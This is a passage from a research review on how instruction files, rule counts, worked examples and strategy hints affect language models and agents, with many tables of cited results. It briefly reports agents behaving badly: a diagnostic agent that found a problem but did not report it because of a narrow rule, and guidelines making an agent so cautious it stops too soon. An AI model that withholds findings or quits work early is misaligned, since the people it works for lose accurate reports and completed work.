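The formula assumes that p stays the same as N grows and that one failure doesn't affect the chance of another. Figures from Harada and colleagues, which Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reports, show how much the first assumption matters. GPT-4o kept a rule 94% of the time when it was the only one and 85% of the time when there were ten. It kept all ten in 21% of its answers. Using the 94% figure, p^N predicts 54%. Using the 85% figure, it predicts 20%, which is almost exactly right. (The match may be partly luck, as some rules were much harder than others.)

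One reason p falls is that rules for a single piece of text interfere with each other. Every required word in Eliav's essays had to suit the topic and fit within the word limit. Kutomanov argues that adding such rules makes the task itself harder, so a falling score can't show how many rules a model can keep track of.

Kutomanov's own test avoids conflict between rules. The model receives a meaningless string of words and a list of substitutions, such as replacing "lake" with "stone" wherever it appears. Each rule applies to a different word, so following one doesn't restrict the others. Kutomanov defines instruction capacity as the number of rules a model can be given while still getting a set share of the replacements right. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% correct. Performance still declined as the list grew, so conflict between rules can't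 be the only cause.

A model with a capacity of 37 rules can still make mistakes when applying all 37. If errors were independent, a text that used each rule once would be error-free only 15% of the time.

GPT-4o mini was also less accurate when the rules applied more often. With eight rules, it got about half the replacements right when the text contained only the eight words to be replaced, and nearly all of them right when the text contained 64 different words. When every word needed replacing, its capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules. The number of lines in a prompt is therefore only a rough measure of the load on the model.

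The second assumption, independence, fails when one mistake causes many others. In 34% of requests, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text or stopped early, and every replacement after that point counted as wrong. When failures cluster like this, more answers are perfect than p^N predicts, as with repeated runs of the same task. Similarly, an agent that misreads a booking record could break several fare rules at once.

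### Longer files with the same rule

A longer instruction file doesn't always make a rule harder to follow. McMillan gave Claude Code one easy rule, to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, and placed it in files of 25 to 500 lines. Over 1,650 sessions, most of them with Sonnet 4.6, the file's length, the rule's position in it, and a contradictory instruction in another file had no detectable effect on how often the agent added the comment.

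This is compatible with Eliav's results. Eliav counted a model as failing if it broke any of its rules, while McMillan checked only one rule, surrounded by ordinary project advice that was mostly unrelated to it. In *SkillsBench*, agents gained least from the longest skill documents, but those documents were paired with different tasks from the shorter ones.

The agent's own output seemed to matter more than the file. Within a session, the odds that Claude Code included the comment fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. The decline was uneven, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. Two of the coding tasks also differed by 26 points, even though the agent wrote a similar number of functions for each.

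### What happens when a skill gains a rule

Comparing an agent with and without a whole file can't show what a single line contributes. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating that by comparing old and new versions of real skills. They collected 2,608 pairs and selected revisions that added a rule naming a specific command, path or identifier. They then wrote requests that needed the new rule and tested them with both versions of the skill.

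With the new version of the skill, the share of single answers that followed the rule rose by 41 points on average across 16 open models. In one case, the added rule was to run a command called `allium check`, and compliance rose from 7% to 99%. Adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect, so the gain didn't come from having a longer prompt. Most of the gain came from rules that named something the old skill had never mentioned.

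The effect on results was smaller. Four agents carried out tasks in a closed test environment and took the required action 23 points more often with the new version. For three of them, human judges who didn't know which version the agent had used rated the finished work correct 10 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by only 6 points on this measure, well within the margin of error. These figures come from different sets of models and tasks, so the drop from 41 to 10 exaggerates how often better compliance fails to produce better results. But an agent can run the exact command it was given and still produce the wrong result.

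Adding a rule also improved compliance less when the skill took up more of the model's context. The gain was 42 points when the skill was short and 27 when it filled three-quarters of the usable window, which Wang and colleagues capped at 8,192 tokens. In a separate test, they surrounded the skill with text that an agent accumulates, such as tool descriptions and earlier steps. About three-fifths of the gain remained at 15,000 tokens and two-fifths at 40,000. All the models ran with reasoning disabled, and the open ones were small, so the effect may be different in a large reasoning model.

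Wang and colleagues chose requests for which the rule was relevant, but they estimate that only about 25% of later changes to the same parts of a project needed it. If so, the average gain in taking the required action falls from 23 points to about 6, while the agent still has to read the extra text every time it loads the skill. Models also applied the new rules slightly too widely, using the named command or path 2 to 6 points more often on requests that didn't call for it.

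For one in five combinations of rule and model, adding the rule made the prompt longer without measurably changing compliance. Wang and colleagues looked at 55 rules that had this result on at least half the models. The models already did what 27 of them required without being told, and failed to follow the other 28 even when told. A developer can try deleting a rule that the agent follows anyway. If the agent ignores a rule that matters, the developer needs to rewrite it or enforce it in software.

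### Why instruction files grow

Instruction files tend to grow because people add a rule when they notice an agent's mistake, but seldom have a reason to revisit it. When a newer model no longer needs the rule, nothing goes wrong, so nobody thinks to remove it.

Of the revised skills that Wang and colleagues studied, 60% became longer and 24% became shorter. The median change was 18 extra words, but the mean was 101 because some skills grew much more. They also cite Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, who found that instruction files in 1,925 repositories changed through frequent small additions.

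Deleting a rule is also risky. When Wang and colleagues tested rules that maintainers had removed, compliance was 27 to 33 points lower without them. Someone who inherits a long file can't easily tell which rules still matter, so the safe choice is to leave them all in.

*Prompts are the new legacy code*, by the cloud company Upsun, describes an agent in one of the company's products that diagnoses slow software. The agent found a problem but did not report it because of a narrow rule that someone had added months earlier for an unrelated case. Upsun also found that asking a model to shorten a prompt tended to backfire, because the model fixed the latest failure by adding another special case.

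*Context Engineering for Coding Agents* recommends building up an instruction file gradually, partly because models may no longer need advice that was necessary six months earlier.

### How Anthropic shortened its own prompt

Anthropic has cut the system prompt of Claude Code at least twice. It doesn't publish the prompt, but users can see parts of it while the program runs. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the versions before and after the release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic removed 26 lines and added 7, which shortened the prompt from 188 lines to 169. Some of the deleted lines were quick fixes that training seemed to have made unnecessary.

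Anthropic announced a second, much larger cut in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), which said that the company had removed over 80% of the prompt for its more advanced models. Upsun names the author as Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, and reports that Claude Code's scores on coding evaluations did not fall after the cut. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar says that the new models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. Simon Willison, who interviewed the Claude Code team, reports that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer best practice for Fable 5 or even Opus 4.8.

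If the scores stayed the same, the deleted text had probably stopped helping, but it wasn't necessarily doing harm. Unlike most developers, Anthropic can also train its models to work well in its own product, Claude Code, and so move a rule from the prompt into the weights. An airline that deletes its refund policy from the prompt can't expect the next model to know it.

Shorter prompts don't necessarily make the whole agent cheaper to run. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who kept the model fixed across 35 releases of the scaffold around it. Tokens per task rose by more than 70%, with no significant gain in the share of tasks solved. Releases can change tools and how the agent handles context as well as prompts, so instructions may account for only part of the increase.

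### Upsun's attempt to do the same

Shihipar's post prompted Upsun to try a similar cut on Dispatch, a product whose agent reviews code. The company removed about 80% of the system prompt, along with four sub-agents that had each checked the same code for a different type of defect. It reports that, with Claude Opus 5, quality did not change, reviews were about 25% faster, and the cost per review fell by more than half.

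Upsun was reporting on its own product, and it had only 25 handwritten test cases, too few to reveal a modest loss of quality. It also removed five cases that the shorter prompt had failed, arguing that the old prompt passed them only because it contained a phrase that happened to match. Upsun may well be right, since developers had spent months adjusting the old prompt to pass those tests, but removing failures after seeing the results favours the new prompt. A fresh set of cases would have been a fairer test.

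Upsun changed the prompt and the sub-agents at the same time, so the savings may have little to do with instructions. Previously, four sub-agents each read the same files and reasoned about them separately. Replacing them with a single reviewer would have cut the cost substantially even with a prompt of the same length.

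## Do instructions hurt models that reason before answering?

Before reasoning models existed, developers often got better answers by asking the model to work step by step or showing it a few worked examples. Reasoning models write out their working without being asked, and the companies that built the first ones warned developers against these techniques. DeepSeek cautioned in its 2025 report on R1 that worked examples in the prompt could lower the model's scores. OpenAI advised developers using its early reasoning models to keep prompts simple and not to ask for step-by-step thinking. Anthropic similarly advises changing the effort level before adding instructions about how to think.

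Since then, some researchers have claimed more broadly that the better a model reasons, the more instructions hurt its performance. The evidence is mixed. One model lost up to 19 points when researchers asked it to reason less, but other instructions helped reasoning models, and several of the reported losses reflect differences on only a few problems.

### Worked examples and step-by-step prompts

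*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares worked examples with lighter guidance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. None of the three small models tested is a reasoning model in the sense used here, which is a model that writes out private reasoning before its answer. But Mistral tuned one of them, Mathstral-7B, for multi-step mathematics, and it sets out its steps without being asked.

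| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Examples from the dataset (best score) | The model's own solutions as examples (best score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points and Qwen's by one, but raised Llama's by 13. (The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with these examples as 83.4%, which would make the drop about five points, but the results table includes a score of 87.6%.) The step-by-step phrase raised all three models' scores, though the two stronger models gained only 2.3 points each.

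The experiment also shows that a scoring method can easily make a prompt look harmful. Each dataset example ended with the answer in a fixed format. After seeing one example, Qwen rarely copied the format, so a program that searched for it scored the model's solutions at 3.0%. When Pushkin and colleagues prompted Qwen to give its final answer as a number, the same solutions scored 86.9%.

### Did examples help the small R1 models?

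In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), Ge, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek's warning directly and reached the opposite conclusion. They gave seven reasoning models problems from six maths datasets. Five of the models were small versions of R1 that DeepSeek made by training other companies' open models on R1's outputs. Adding either the step-by-step phrase or five worked examples raised accuracy in 72% of comparisons.

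Some of the gains were enormous. These are the scores for the R1 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Model | Problem only | Step-by-step phrase | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| R1-7B | 7% | 7% | 20% |
| R1-8B | 37% | 3% | 23% |
| R1-14B | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| R1-32B | 10% | 13% | 43% |

With a single example, R1-32B did better still, at 57%.

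The first column looks wrong, though. R1-8B solved 11 problems without help, while R1-32B, a model four times its size, solved three. The set-up was probably holding the other models back. Ge and colleagues gave R1-8B its problems in a "User" and "Assistant" format, but gave the other four a bare "Question" and "Answer" template. R1-32B produced an average of 414 phrases such as "Wait" per AIME problem, compared with 60 for R1-8B, so it seems to have kept reconsidering without making progress. With five examples, R1-32B's average fell to about three. The examples may have made up for a bad template, so this result doesn't show that they would help the model when a developer runs it properly.

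R1-8B started with a much higher score, and both prompts made it worse on the hard problems. On AIME, it got 11 answers right without them, 7 with examples, and 1 with the step-by-step phrase. On AMC 2023, another competition, it fell from 25 out of 40 to 20 with examples and 21 with the phrase. These results fit DeepSeek's warning better than Ge and colleagues' conclusion. But this is only one model, and both prompts raised its score by about 20 points on a set of SAT questions, which were easier.

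### A strict prompt for GPT-4o and GPT-5

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K. The first contained only the problem, and the second added a request to think step by step. In the third, Khan told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense, and show all its arithmetic.

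| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
| Strict rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

GPT-4o scored best with the strict rules, but GPT-5 scored lower with them than with the step-by-step request. Khan calls this the "Prompting Inversion" and argues that rules that prevent mistakes in a weaker model restrict a stronger one. In one example, a phone was described as "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. GPT-5 answered that it was three years old, but the expected answer was two.

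But GPT-5 got 1,238 problems right both with the strict rules and with no instructions. The rules lowered its score only in comparison with the step-by-step request, which is the kind of instruction OpenAI had told developers to leave out. So the same table can support the opposite lesson, that a light instruction still helps a reasoning model.

The evidence for GPT-4o's side of the inversion is also weak, because its four-point advantage from the strict rules is a difference of only four problems. GPT-5's gap on the full set is 31 problems, which is unlikely to be chance, but some of it may come from the scoring. Khan's program looked for a labelled final answer and otherwise took the last number in the response. The problem-only prompt never asked for a clearly stated answer, so the program may have picked the wrong number more often from those responses.

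It isn't certain which model Khan tested. The listed name, `gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01`, includes a date from the year before OpenAI released GPT-5. Khan also reports setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, but Schepanowski and Ling (2025) found in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* that the GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1.

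### Examples on a task with room to improve

Strong models already do well on GSM8K, so a prompt can't improve their scores much. Schepanowski and Ling instead used the 8-puzzle, a task that models mostly fail. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The models had to list every move without running code.

Each model attempted the same 50 puzzles with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second added three worked examples that showed the board after every move. The third used the same three boards but demonstrated a simple search that chose moves based on how far the tiles were from their final positions.

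GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22% with the worked examples and 30% with the search examples. The rise from about four puzzles to 15 is hard to attribute to chance. The examples took only three, five and six moves to solve, while 8-puzzles can take up to 31, so the model was applying the method to much harder cases.

Schepanowski and Ling write that the same prompts made GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro perform worse. GPT-5-mini also started at about 8% and did worse with both sets of examples, but it solved at least one puzzle each time, so it lost at most three. It also refused or asked for clarification much more often, which is better evidence that the examples confused it. Gemini solved one puzzle with the rules alone and none with examples, which is too small a difference to show whether the examples hurt it.

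After a failure, the researchers let each model try up to three more times from the last valid board. Some retries came with no feedback, some with a description of the mistake, and some with that description plus the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-Thinking did better with more detailed feedback when its prompt contained the search examples, and eventually solved 68% of the puzzles. On the same puzzles, both it and GPT-5-mini did worse as the feedback became more detailed if their prompts contained the ordinary worked examples instead.

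### Strategy advice on hard puzzles

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing et al., 2026) tested nine additions to a prompt for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning turned on. The task was Bridges, a puzzle where the player connects numbered islands so that each has the right number of bridges, no bridges cross, and all the islands are connected. The standard prompt already contained the rules and one solved puzzle. The model attempted 50 medium and 50 hard puzzles with each version of the prompt.

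| Added to the prompt | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 40% |
| Advice to backtrack from dead ends | 84% | 28% |
| Advice to plan and make forced moves first | 78% | 30% |
| Advice to check the finished solution | 78% | 24% |
| Example showing only moves and grids | 76% | 42% |
| Example with each move explained | 86% | 28% |
| Two examples with each move explained | 76% | 30% |
| Example that begins with a plan | 74% | 30% |
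| Short example of recovering from a mistake | 86% | 36% |
| The same recovery with explanations | 80% | 30% |

On the medium puzzles, the additions made no difference overall, and the nine scores average almost exactly 80%. On the hard puzzles, the nine scores average 31%, and eight of them are below the standard prompt's 40%.

Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that longer prompts were associated with lower accuracy on the hard puzzles. Their table doesn't support this very well, because the lowest score came from a brief instruction to check the solution, and a recovery example of about 100 lines did better than a single sentence about backtracking. If the additions did harm, length doesn't explain which ones did the most.

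The harm itself is also uncertain. The largest drop, from 40% to 24%, is only eight puzzles, and a gap that size would appear slightly less than one time in ten if the prompts made no difference. The alternative prompts did worse in eight of nine comparisons, but all nine use the same baseline, so a lucky run by DeepSeek V3.2 with the standard prompt would make almost every alternative look harmful. In another experiment in the same paper, the model solved only 32% of 100 hard Bridges puzzles, even though the researchers had given it about the first 15% of each solution. Those puzzles were different and required a stricter output format, so the comparison is rough, but it makes a true baseline below 40% quite plausible.

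The evidence shows that the advice failed to help and that other changes helped far more. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 40% to 74% when Maniparambil and colleagues wrote the hard puzzles as rows of comma-separated numbers instead of a drawing made of text characters. The model apparently had trouble reading the board, a problem that advice about backtracking doesn't address.

### Asking a model to reason less

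The largest loss in a recent study came from instructions that discouraged reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered almost 3,800 coding questions from six benchmark settings, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined.

Twist and colleagues added one of four instructions to every question. One was to keep the reasoning brief, and another limited it to 8,000 tokens. A third discouraged step-by-step reasoning in favor of a brief look at inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices. The fourth, a method called Plan-and-Solve, was to plan in a structured way, with no limit on the plan's length.

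Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by an average of 17 to 19 points when it was asked either to be brief or to skip step-by-step reasoning. With so many questions, a drop that large can't be noise. But its accuracy was largely unchanged under an explicit 8,000-token limit, and Plan-and-Solve didn't consistently improve any of the models. Most of the other changes in accuracy were modest.

A 17-point loss is less surprising given how much Qwen3-32B gained from reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised its score by 25 points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests, two sets of competitive-programming problems. An instruction that makes the model skip some of that reasoning could easily lower its score by that much. This is a good reason not to tell a strong model to think less on hard problems, but it doesn't show that adding a page of refund rules would make the model perform worse.

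The same instructions helped some smaller models, because those models often ran out of tokens while still reasoning and never gave an answer. Qwen3-8B did this on 21.4% of questions. Telling it to briefly consider a few aspects of the problem cut that to 3.6% and left accuracy about the same. But all four instructions made OpenReason-7B run out of tokens more often.

The models were also bad at keeping to a stated limit. Telling them to use no more than 8,000 tokens made only OLMo3-7B exceed that length much less often, from 36% of questions to 22%. When Twist and colleagues instead had software cut the reasoning off and start the answer, CodeReason-7B's accuracy rose by almost 20 points with a well-chosen limit. Developers who want shorter reasoning will usually get better results by changing a setting than by asking for it in the prompt.

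### The same advice with thinking on and off

None of these studies can isolate the effect of reasoning, because models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 also differ in many other ways. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) ran a better test in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*. They gave two Qwen3 models and two of Google's Gemma 4 models the same instructions with reasoning on and off.

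Faisal and colleagues first ran each model with thinking on and off, and collected the problems where thinking changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. They used GPT-5.4-mini to generate possible explanations for why the reasoning had helped or hurt, and GPT-5.4 to condense these into three candidate prompts. They then kept the prompt with the best average score across both modes on a separate set of problems. The selected prompts added only 56 tokens on average. One prompt for predicting whether a program would crash instructed the model to trace the program step by step, check input types first, and not repair malformed input.

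With thinking off, scores improved in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 3.5 points:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | +2.3 | +3.3 | +4.4 | +4.8 |
| Predicting crashes | +11.5 | +7.4 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Predicting a program's input | +2.0 | +7.9 | +2.8 | +1.5 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.8 | 0.0 |

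With thinking on, scores improved in 12 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points. All four models still improved at predicting crashes and inputs, but some got worse on the other two tasks.

This is the clearest evidence that reasoning changes the value of advice, and it shows a smaller benefit, with a few losses, rather than general harm. We should partly expect the smaller benefit, because Faisal and colleagues built the prompts by summarising what a model does when it thinks, then gave them to a model that was already thinking. Scores also started higher with thinking on, so they had less room to rise. Each figure is based on one answer per problem, sampled with some randomness, so a small loss on one task may be noise.

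Advice did not make up for turning thinking off in the Qwen3 models, which scored 16.8 points lower on average with advice alone than with thinking alone. The Gemma models scored only 1.3 points lower. For them, the advice, a short prompt, recovered about two-thirds of the gain from thinking, with 36% fewer output tokens.

Faisal and colleagues also compared their short prompts with those from GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, with thinking off. GEPA's prompts added about 700 tokens, more than ten times as many as the short prompts. The two methods scored almost the same on average, but there were large differences in both directions. GEPA scored 18.9 points higher with one Gemma model on predicting inputs and 11.3 points lower with Qwen3-4B on writing programs. Prompts also helped much less when used with a different model. A model gained 3.5 points from advice based on its own mistakes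 and 1.3 from advice based on another model's.

### Puzzles and agents

All the prompt comparisons in these seven studies use problems with a single answer, such as a number, a program or a list of moves. None measures whether added instructions make an agent better or worse at its job.

The closest Maniparambil and colleagues come to testing this is a side experiment in which DeepSeek V3.2 solved hard Bridges puzzles by calling tools that made moves and reported the state of the board. One tool redrew the puzzle as text. The model called it about eight times per puzzle despite instructions not to, a common problem with agents. When the researchers removed the tool, accuracy rose from 42% to 46%, which was only two more puzzles.

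Results for instructions are better in the studies that do use agents. Qwen3-4B was reasoning before its calls when it made its large gain on multi-turn tool calling, and the agents that gained from expert-written skills in *SkillsBench* ran at high reasoning effort. Some instructions had no effect or hurt performance on particular tasks, but there is no sign that instructions generally hurt models that reason.

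These results are compatible with the puzzle studies because the instructions were different. A puzzle contains everything the model needs, so instructions could add little except advice on how to think. A skill or a policy document can give an agent information it lacks.

None of these experiments separates the effect of the kind of instruction from the effect of the kind of task. To do that, researchers could keep an airline agent's policy fixed, add only a few lines of advice on how to think, and run the agent many times with thinking on and off. If the model always reasons, they could vary its effort level instead.

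## How can instructions interfere with a model's reasoning?

Researchers have proposed several ways an instruction could make a reasoning model worse at a task. A worked example could lead the model to copy the wrong solution. Following the instruction could take up reasoning the problem needed. Advice could push the model towards a method it can't carry out, and guidelines could make an agent so cautious that it stops too soon.

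If researchers add an instruction to a prompt, change nothing else, and the score falls, they know the instruction caused the fall. Finding out why is much harder, because they also have to alter the steps between the prompt and the answer, and few have tried. Most proposed explanations come from reading reasoning traces afterwards or from a developer's impressions.

### Worked examples that resemble the problem

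One possible explanation for DeepSeek's warning about worked examples is simply that people wrote most of the standard examples for weaker models, so they may be worse than what a reasoning model writes on its own. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* with much better examples. For each question, software searched a large collection for the most similar problems and put them in the prompt, along with DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning about them. The questions came from AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

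All five models did worse with examples on both tests, and more examples caused larger losses. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on GPQA were smaller, at 4–8% with three examples. Two of the models had learned to reason by imitating R1, so an unfamiliar style probably didn't cause the losses. The models also did reasonably well without examples, unlike most of the models Ge and colleagues tested. This is good causal evidence that long examples can hurt accuracy.

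The explanation is less well supported. Wang and colleagues argue that models copy steps from problems that look similar and fail to pick up the methods that would transfer. Their evidence is mainly a few cases, and one of them doesn't support the argument. That case is an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. In the example given to the model, R1 had split the same digits into two groups with sums of about 18, for a different purpose. The model then concluded, correctly, that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add up to 18.

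This is correct, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a copied mistake. The digits total 36, and a number is divisible by 11 only if its two sums of alternating digits are equal or differ by a multiple of 11. With these digits, both sums must be 18. The model may have gone wrong elsewhere, perhaps by forgetting that the last digit must be even.

A more convincing case is a problem about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides. The example ruled out adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied that stricter rule. Wang and colleagues say the model failed to transfer the example's method of listing the forbidden patterns, but it seems just as likely to have copied the example's rule.

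Like any instruction, an example can affect both the reasoning trace and the answer that follows it, so Wang and colleagues also tested where the damage occurs. The model reasoned with one example in the prompt, but the example was removed before it answered, leaving only the question and the trace. Its accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt throughout, but still lower than with no example. So some of the harm occurred while the model was writing the answer, and the rest came from the example's effect on the trace.

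Similarity may not have been to blame, because the examples were also very long, and an equally long trace about an unrelated problem might have done as much damage. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also gave models a worked example that resembled the problem, and Qwen3-14B's score on AIME 2025 only fell from 70.7% to 70.3%. The two studies used different models and examples, but an example that resembles the problem is evidently not always harmful.

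Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Insight-to-Solve, in which the model compares the example question with the new one and notes which methods might carry over. It then solves the new problem using those notes but not the example's reasoning trace. The 7-billion-parameter R1 model scored 48% on AIME 2025 this way, compared with 42% with no example. When it also checked and revised its reasoning, it scored 51.3%.

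Some of this gain comes from working on the problem several times. When the same model answered three times and kept the most common answer, it scored 46.7%, and with 32 answers it scored 52%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and each score is an average over five runs, so the gap between 46.7% and 48% is two answers out of 150. The remedy improves the score, but that improvement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

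### Reasoning spent on following instructions

The idea of a "compliance tax on reasoning" comes from *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Land's system collects up to 29 answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, then has GPT-5.2 compare the reasoning behind them and choose among them. It solved 72.9% of the semi-private puzzles, the highest score on the official leaderboard when the results came out in February 2026.

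During development, Land tried prompts that told the models to identify the objects, then describe the transformation, then apply it. Other prompts suggested looking for symmetry or rotation, or required a strict output format. Land reports that the more prescriptive a prompt was, the worse the system did on the hardest puzzles. The proposed reason is that a model uses part of its reasoning to follow the template. It can still solve an easy puzzle with the rest, but on a hard one it may never reach the unusual idea it needs.

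For now this is a developer's guess. Land gives no scores for the discarded prompts and ran few controlled comparisons, since each full run cost about $2,400. Land also mentions another explanation, based on the system's design. The system chooses among 29 answers, so it benefits when they differ. A template that steers every attempt towards the same wrong answer would lower the system's score even if the average attempt were as good as before. Land also kept four attempts in which the prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to reason more extensively, so not every instruction about thinking did harm.

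In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) examined how instructions affect the reasoning itself. They gave agents 24 small coding tasks and varied the wording of the request. For seven open models whose reasoning was available, another language model then counted what was in 2,801 traces, without being shown which prompt the agent had received.

| Added instruction | Amount of reasoning | What the extra reasoning contained |
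|---|---|---|
| Think very deeply and consider every possibility | 1.6–2.2 times the baseline | No median increase in useful steps |
| Develop several approaches, compare them, then choose | 2.4–7.4 times | About 3.5 more candidate approaches, of which the agent discarded about 3 |
| Be absolutely certain and keep re-verifying | 1.3–1.9 times | Repeated checks of things already settled |

"Useful steps" here means forming hypotheses, gathering evidence, verifying, and tying claims to the code. A long prompt that only restated the task cost about the same as the baseline, so the increases came from what the instructions asked for, not their length.

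Weinberger and Hozez compared prompts on the same tasks and models, so the prompts caused the difference in the amount of reasoning. The claim that the extra text was useless is less certain. When a different model repeated the counting, its counts agreed only modestly with the original ones overall, with a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was better for discarded approaches and repeated checks, but the result for deep thinking isn't based on those counts.

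Asking the agents for several approaches changed their success rate from 96.5% to 95.2%, which could be chance. This is evidence of wasted money, but it isn't enough to support Land's explanation. Instructions that use up reasoning hurt accuracy only if the model can do a limited amount of it, and these models simply reasoned for longer. Instructions could still leave too little room for the problem if the model reaches a token limit, as some of Twist and colleagues' models did, or if added text competes for space in the context, as Maniparambil and colleagues suggest. But Weinberger and Hozez's tasks were too easy to reveal much of a loss or a benefit.

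### Can a model use someone else's strategy?

Good advice might also fail because it differs from how the model would have approached the problem. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested an extreme version of this by inserting text into the reasoning traces of 15 open models.

In one test, researchers took a problem the model could solve, cut off its reasoning partway, and inserted a passage of its reasoning about a different question. The model had to abandon the digression and return to the original problem. On maths problems that all 15 models always solved without interruption, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. Stronger models did not reliably recover more often. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on ordinary maths benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the benchmarks and recovered 98.4% of the time.

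In the other test, Li and Goyal chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, and started its reasoning trace with part of a stronger model's reasoning. On maths problems that were too hard for all ten models, none solved more than 9.2% with this help. They didn't do better when the help came from the model that had supplied their training data.

The 9.2% ceiling is partly due to the difficulty of those problems. When Li and Goyal picked difficult problems separately for each model, the models solved 20–35% of them with help. In coding, some models solved nearly half of the shared problems, but most of the borrowed reasoning already contained the answer.

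These experiments show that foreign text in a reasoning trace can throw a model off, and that the model often fails to recover even when the trace started well. They are weaker evidence about prompts. An instruction telling an airline agent to check the fare rules comes from outside the trace, and the agent can plan how to follow it. The digressions were also about entirely different questions, which is much more disruptive than awkward advice.

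Liang and colleagues tested something closer to advice. They collected 4,895 competition problems, each with one solution by a person and one by a model, and extracted the general strategies behind the solutions, such as splitting the problem into cases or using coordinates. They then gave a model one strategy as a hint and measured how often it solved the problem. They call this the strategy's executability:

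U = P(correct answer | problem, strategy, model, prompting method)

The definition distinguishes how often a strategy appears in correct solutions from how much it helps a particular model as a hint. Liang and colleagues found that a strategy's frequency often didn't match its usefulness as a hint. For example, model-written solutions rarely used geometric similarity, but hints to use it worked better when they came from human solutions.

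In a further test, they gave models small sets of hints. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over five runs:

| Guidance | Held-out competition problems | AIME 2025 | Apex (very hard problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 70.7% | 11.0% |
| One worked example | 67.6% | 70.3% | 11.4% |
| Hints from model-written solutions | 68.2% | 72.0% | 12.7% |
| Hints from human solutions | 69.4% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
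| Hints chosen for predicted executability | 70.2% | 74.7% | 14.7% |

Hints from model-written solutions worked slightly worse than hints from human-written ones, which suggests that models aren't limited to their own kind of strategy. Both kinds of hint raised accuracy for all three models on all three problem sets, although the model-derived hints lowered it on some topics. Qwen3-14B also reasoned less with the chosen hints than with none, whereas a compliance tax would have made it reason more.

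The choice of hint matters, but the reasons are still open to interpretation. Liang and colleagues suggest that human hints help when the hard part is finding the right way to see a problem, while model-derived hints help when the hard part is carrying out many explicit steps.

### Guidelines that make an agent stop too soon

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, built a system that writes guidelines for agents while they work. When an agent makes an error or finishes part of a task, SCOPE reads the record of the run, writes a lesson, and adds it to the agent's prompt. Pei and colleagues tried putting these guidelines in different places on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web research and other tools:

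| Where the guidelines went | Tasks solved | Errors | Step limit reached | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 32.7% | 1,714 | 255 times | 9,824 |
| System prompt | 46.1% | 1,461 | 227 times | 7,430 |
| User's message | 41.2% | 1,000 | 130 times | 7,408 |
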